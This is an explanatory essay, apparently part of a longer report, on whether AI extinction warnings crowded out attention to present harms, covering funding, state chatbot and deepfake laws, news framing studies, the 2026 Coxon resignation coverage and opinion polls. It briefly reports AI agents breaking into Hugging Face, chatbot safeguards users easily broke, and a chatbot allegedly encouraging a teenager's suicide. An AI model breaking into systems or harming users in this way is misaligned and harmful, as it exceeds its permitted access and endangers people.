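Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a late 2023 survey by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, as evidence that present harms kept their share of attention. Grunewald looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers and funding.

Biden's executive order was the most important American policy after the two statements, and it dealt with present harms at length. Google searches for AI ethics and for several well-known critics of present harms mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. Searches for copyright may have been an exception, but people make them for many reasons unrelated to AI. Work on present harms also continued to receive grants. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI,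 and $1.1 million to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute.

The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 did not fit this pattern, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Grunewald thought an international meeting was the right place to discuss dangers that cross borders, much as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution. That explanation is fair, though bias and misinformation also cross borders.

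The survey covered only a few months, and foundations often take longer than that to change their plans. Interest in everything about AI was also growing fast after ChatGPT, so interest in present harms could have risen less than it would have without the warnings.

Later promises of money don't suggest a decline. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on people and society, and two years later the MacArthur Foundation and others promised a larger sum. The two sums may overlap, and some of the money may not be granted.

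Work on extinction also has rich funders. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, along with the British summit and SB 1047, as signs of an unprecedented level of concern. But Buterin made the gift in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 can't have prompted it. A gift also takes money away from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on that work. Someone who gives to prevent extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics, or kept the money.

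### Deepfakes, chatbots and children

American state legislation is a larger sample than one governor's decisions. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), state legislators introduced an estimated 86 bills on private companies' use of AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025.

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 state AI laws enacted in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. Of the 2025 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes. California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York were among the most prominent, but they were only two of the 144. By 1 July 2026, states had enacted another 109 AI laws, and 28 about data centres, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

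Harm to children is a useful test because it became a major issue while the companies' leaders were still warning about extinction. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. Other families had already sued Character.AI.

Legislators responded quickly. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states that had passed laws on conversational chatbots by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes their common requirements. Chatbots designed to act as companions must remind users that they aren't human, and their operators must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Most of the states also require companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from having sexual or romantic exchanges with children. Connecticut and Washington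 require hourly reminders for minors that the chatbot isn't human.

Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* records that some bills were vetoed, in California in 2025 and Arizona in 2026. These vetoes aren't evidence of distraction, because legislators had already given the bills their attention.

The laws show that years of extinction warnings didn't prevent action on a serious present harm, but the warnings may still have distracted from less dramatic ones. A teenager's death draws sympathy from both parties, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Only 28 of the 144 laws of 2025 placed duties on private companies, and most of those were narrow. Few required anything close to the broad disclosure that Gebru and her colleagues had asked for. The industry's lobbying and the Trump administration's efforts to limit state laws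 explain this more directly than talk of extinction does.

The test is also limited because most of these laws passed before alarm about extinction rose sharply in September 2026. Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by July, so any effect of the new alarm on state laws would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

### Who sets the agenda inside governments?

The critics' best reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that public opinion doesn't decide what officials work on. A minister can make extinction the subject of a summit while voters worry mainly about their jobs. A foundation that hires experts in one danger may then receive proposals mostly about that danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas,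 funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

Events in Britain partly support this reply. The government created an AI Safety Institute at the time of its 2023 summit. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government did choose some dangers over others, but it cited national security and crime as its reasons, and the institute's new work included fraud and child abuse images, which are also present harms.

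The reply fits American state governments less well. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published one. These committees advise legislators and governors on AI, so their reports are a reasonable record of what was on the agenda. None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones, although 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison did. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 61 percent of the reports, close to the 70 percent for the research papers.

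The committees still neglected some present harms. Damage to the environment came up in 16 percent of the reports and 38 percent of the papers, and people losing control over their own decisions came up in 5 percent of the reports and 33 percent of the papers. Talk of extinction is probably not the cause, since none of the reports mentioned AI turning against people. The committees put more effort into describing AI's benefits than any of its risks, and they heard more from industry than from the public. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three represented civic groups.

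Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, reached a similar conclusion about Congress. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas came up repeatedly, mostly from industry: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead. Altman told the senators that future AI might help to cure cancer, and that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world. In Leach's view, the promised benefits made present harms seem worth accepting, and the belief that AI was inevitable made strict rules seem pointless.

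Leach grouped the testimony into themes by judging what the speakers meant, and another reader might group it differently. The hearings' subjects are easier to check. One of the six hearings was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes, so the hearings covered present problems even in the year after the extinction statement.

Both studies found that officials often gave present harms little attention and listened mainly to companies, which supports part of the critics' argument. But they suggest that hopes for AI did more to cause this than fears of extinction did. Neither study covers how foundations chose their grants or how national agencies divided their staff, and the critics' reply remains hardest to test in those areas.

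## How have news media framed AI risk?

Most people learn about AI's dangers mainly from the news. Journalists choose which dangers to cover, whom to quote, and what to emphasize or leave out. Researchers call this framing, because these choices suggest what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. For example, if a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, a reporter could focus on the company's carelessness, the teenager's loneliness or the lack of a law, and all three articles could be true.

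Companies promoting their products prompted much of the early British coverage of AI. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. More than half were about new industry products, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cited these figures in 2023. The researchers added that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand.

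### How AI stories get written

When a company releases a model, it gives reporters a date, a demonstration and people to interview, so they can finish the story the same day. Investigating whether hiring software rejects people unfairly can take months, and the company may refuse to hand over the data. Prominent people also make the work easier. A reporter can quote Musk accurately without knowing whether he is right, and his name attracts readers.

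Extreme claims also attract readers. New Lines Magazine argued that a chatbot able to write working computer code is astonishing, but isn't the "world-shattering sci-fi stuff that grabs headlines".

Few reporters can check such claims themselves, and many newsrooms have no AI reporter to ask. In September 2026, a friend of Emily Forlini, Fortune's AI reporter, asked her in a group chat what she thought about "the impending AI apocalypse". The friend covers arts and culture for a local outlet, and none of the other journalists in the chat covered technology either.

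A reporter who can't check a claim often has to rely on the company's explanation. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that Sam Altman told Fortune that same month that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. EconoTimes later reported that investors had shown less interest than OpenAI expected. Both explanations may be true, but someone who read only the first would have thought OpenAI was making a sacrifice.

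Journalists have also uncovered harm that companies and governments missed or denied. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) mentions investigations of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit more crimes, and of the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In both cases reporters could examine what the software had done to people. They cannot investigate a future extinction that way, so they depend much more on experts when they write about it.

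### Who pays for AI journalism?

Many publishers do business with the companies they cover. OpenAI has signed agreements to use articles from the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp and others. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that the News Corp agreement could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, but later licensed articles to Amazon.

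These ties give publishers conflicting interests. A publisher that licenses its articles gains if AI companies can keep paying, but those companies' chatbots may take its readers. A newspaper that is suing OpenAI has a financial reason to want the public to distrust the company. Publishers usually keep business staff out of news decisions, and there is little direct evidence that licensing deals have changed coverage.

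Charitable donors also pay for some reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays them. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, both of which consider extinction a serious risk. Vox has disclosed that a foundation helping to fund its Future Perfect section gets most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic. According to Vox, the foundation has no say over the articles. Other money goes to reporting on present harms. For instance, the Pulitzer Center pays journalists to investigate how governments and companies use algorithms.

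A donor can influence coverage without asking for a particular article, because a newsroom that gets money for an AI safety reporter will publish more about AI safety. But such reporters don't necessarily favour the companies that share their worries. Shakeel Hashim, whose publication Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms of Anthropic's draft bill.

### How much coverage is about extinction?

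Allaham and colleagues provide the best available count. They searched a news database for English-language articles about AI published from January 2022 to October 2024, and obtained the full text of 42,853 articles from national outlets in 27 countries. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o find the articles that described harmful effects of AI and summarise each effect. The model sorted the resulting 16,312 articles by the kinds of risk they mentioned, and one article could count towards several kinds.

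| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Society, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Thinking and feeling, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Harmful content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of the articles about AI in the sample. Even these figures may overstate how often newspapers discussed extinction, because the category also included wars and cyber conflicts that could follow if people lost control of AI.

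The numbers are approximate. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category, and it performed so poorly on six of the twelve categories that the researchers left those out of the results. They could also get the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the sample underrepresents newspapers that charge their readers.

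Articles about harm to society were seven times as common as articles about extinction, which still makes it hard to argue that extinction crowded other dangers out of the press before late 2024. Critics could reply that a front-page article matters more than one few people read, and the study gave each article the same weight. The study also averaged almost three years of coverage, so extinction's share may have been much higher in the spring of 2023.

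Coverage differed by region and by politics. Existential risk appeared in 9 percent of articles from Europe and the Middle East, and least often in those from Africa. Right-wing outlets mentioned it in 9.1 percent of their articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-wing outlets. They mentioned environmental damage less often, in 0.7 percent of articles compared with 2.4 percent. The political labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets.

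### The same risk in different newspapers

The same three researchers looked more closely at the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used 12,385 articles that described harm from AI, taken from the same period and database as their other study, so the two studies aren't independent. But they used a different list of risks, and GPT-4o matched harms to it much better in a sample of 300 that they checked.

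Newspapers in the six countries emphasised different risks. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles but 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, came up most often in Australia, at 38.6 percent, and least often in the United States, at 31.1 percent. Israeli and South African newspapers wrote the most about discrimination and toxic content, which the researchers think may reflect the conflicts in the Middle East and South Africa's history of apartheid.

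For the United States, the researchers also compared outlets by political leaning:

| Kind of risk | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they often meant something different by it. They complained that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about software that turned down Black mortgage applicants, and about a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system identified her as a suspect. On misuse, right-wing outlets feared that the government would make AI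 "woke", while left-wing outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

When writing about AI safety, left-wing outlets tended to describe products that didn't work well, such as a chatbot with safeguards that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote more about systems that might become powerful enough to wipe out humanity. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few websites that published often could have affected these results.

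In British coverage of AI in 2018, right-leaning outlets emphasised the economy and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy. But Roe and Perkins (2023) found no strong political divide in British headlines about AI from the first months of 2023, and danger was the most common theme.

### Spring 2023

In March 2023 many journalists still found the idea of AI causing human extinction slightly comic. On 30 March a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning in TIME that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people in the room laughed. By June TIME had put "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

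New Lines Magazine's account of the pause letter made it sound more extreme than it was. The letter asked for a temporary pause only on training the most powerful systems, but the magazine described it as "calling for an immediate halt to AI development". The magazine also quoted the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control near the beginning of its article, and mentioned the passages on disinformation and jobs only later.

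Journalists could also influence readers' suspicions by choosing which signatories to emphasize. More than 100 professors of AI signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in May, along with the heads of three leading companies. The New York Times headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders". That was accurate and newsworthy, since companies seldom say their own products could kill everyone. But a headline about professors would have been equally accurate and given readers less reason to suspect a sales pitch.

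Some journalists questioned the warnings immediately. Columbia Journalism Review noted that many experts thought the warnings misplaced or premature, and that critics accused industry leaders of exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. Several newspapers asked whether the companies wanted publicity or favourable regulation.

Public discussion of extinction then faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a March 2026 podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy with Nate Soares, described how people had started using AI for work, school and birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world". The episode's description called the pause letter's signatories "more than 30,000 experts", though anyone could sign.

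### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the industry's race. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic. His best-known claim was that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030. He also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power.

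Each claim needs different evidence. Coxon's colleagues could confirm what people at Anthropic believed, and several did. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Evan Hubinger had written that Coxon was correct. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Showing that the companies were irresponsible would require documents or specific incidents. The claim about future systems was a forecast.

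Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Interviews with Axios, Wired and TIME followed. All four publications or their owners had signed business agreements with OpenAI, but they still publicised an accusation that the company was gambling with people's lives. By Wednesday Coxon had also appeared on television with Anderson Cooper and had his own Wikipedia article. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

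The message wasn't new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023, most from more senior people. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views on X, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read it was much lower, but its view count was still much larger than those of the earlier posts.

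Coxon told Wired that the reason was mainly timing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, so journalists could point to something AI had already done. People were also worried about their jobs and about the electricity that data centres use. Reporters then got a second story when Hubinger, a current employee, confirmed what a former employee had said, and a third when politicians responded. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and British politicians proposed a treaty and a ban.

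It probably also helped that a young man resigning over a matter of conscience is easier to write about than the open letter with 1,100 signatures that employees of the leading companies had published in July. Any reporter can cover a resignation without knowing how a language model is trained.

### The attacks on Coxon

Critics soon asked about Coxon himself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic and noted that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Two days after the post, the conservative website Townhall promised readers a more complicated story in Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*.

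Coxon's short time at Anthropic limits what he could have learned about the company. But he had worked in the industry for about three years, and colleagues who had been at Anthropic longer supported his account of what people there believed. He also told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received any shares: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes a financial motive much less likely, though he may still have wanted attention or influence.

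Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had feared AI before he worked at OpenAI, and that like-minded activists had helped him choose his timing. If so, the popular story of a programmer who became afraid of his own work is misleading. But a long-held belief is more likely to be sincere, and Goertzel himself says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

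On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires alleged that the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. The post, copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), relied on unnamed sources, one of whom claimed that the firm had arranged interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

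If the allegation is true, Coxon misled the public about who was helping him, and journalists should have told their audiences about that help. His interviews would also have reached the news in much the same way as a company's product launch. But a publicist can offer a story without being able to make it draw 100 million views or get a senator to respond. The allegation also doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

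### Did interviewers ask for evidence?

Jones accepts that a rogue AI might build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. But he complains that when insiders put the chance of extinction at 10, 20 or 30 percent, journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence." He writes that companies would pay a great deal for a tenth of the coverage these predictions get for free. Gary Marcus, who doubts that extinction is near, addressed his rebuttal to Anderson Cooper.

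Some journalists did ask for evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, called Coxon's post vague because he hadn't named a project that should be shut down, published an email or described an occasion when executives ignored a warning. Coxon didn't propose a law either. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Coxon told TIME that it was "kind of insane" to call him a doomer, since anyone could look at the chief executives' public statements.

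That answer supports his claim about what the builders believe, but not his claim that they are irresponsible, where Forlini's criticism is strongest. Coxon may have had legal reasons not to publish company documents, but an interviewer could still have asked which safety tests the companies had skipped, or what he had seen that an outside evaluator could check.

Interviewers could have questioned Hubinger's estimate similarly, by asking which steps it depended on and what would make him lower it. Jones goes too far in saying there is no evidence that AI is starting to improve itself, because AI already does part of the programming and research at Anthropic. However, much of the detail comes from Anthropic itself, so reporters have good reason to ask for the records behind it.

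Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, went further, writing that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software had human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. He blamed the technology industry for persuading journalists to say this. But Coxon himself said people didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). The industry also had no single message that September, since Jensen Huang of Nvidia was dismissing the whole idea.

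### Had the press underplayed the risk?

Other commentators thought journalists had said too little about extinction. Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, wrote that the biggest surprise was how few people already knew about the danger. Gizmodo was baffled by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". Both remarks suggest that warnings specialists had known about for years had never reached much of the public.

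The count of articles gives this view some support. If 7 percent of the articles about AI's harms mentioned existential risk, a casual reader could easily have missed the subject between 2022 and 2024. Journalists also tend to drop a story when nothing new happens, so they can neglect a risk that may grow for years without a visible event. The subject returned to the news in 2026 because of a break-in and a resignation, although the basic argument had hardly changed.

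But a count can't settle whether 7 percent was too little, because that depends on how serious the risk is. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the risk will think 7 percent far too low, while someone who considers the danger imaginary will think it too high. The press may also have made both mistakes, neglecting the subject for two years and then repeating the most frightening version of it for two weeks.

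### What the polls show

By autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reported that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

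A person who puts the chance of disaster from AI at 1 percent could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it, so these numbers don't mean that 73 percent of Americans expect to die because of AI. People can also think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs or dislike data centres, without believing that it could cause extinction.

These polls don't show whether the coverage of Coxon frightened people, because each measured concern at only one time, and concern may already have been high before he resigned. The break-in at Hugging Face, the companies' own warnings and people's experience of AI at work could all have increased concern in the same months. Public fear can also increase coverage, because editors publish more about a danger when they notice that their audience is afraid of it.

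Earlier polls show how hard these causes are to separate. In regular Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. That period included the pause letter and the extinction statement, but also the spread of ChatGPT. The share was still 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, when there was much less talk of extinction, so public concern stayed high without constant apocalyptic headlines.

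Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In the survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, European outlets also wrote about existential risk unusually often. But those articles were in English, and most Europeans read their news in other languages. The regions also differ in many other ways, such as how much people expect to gain from new technology.

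Experiments can isolate the effect of coverage by randomly assigning what people read. When Hoes and Gilardi did this, a few headlines about extinction made people only slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their participants read five headlines once, whereas in September 2026 people encountered the same story for days on their phones, on television and in conversations with friends. To measure the effect of such repeated exposure, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after it, and compare those who followed the story with similar people who missed it.
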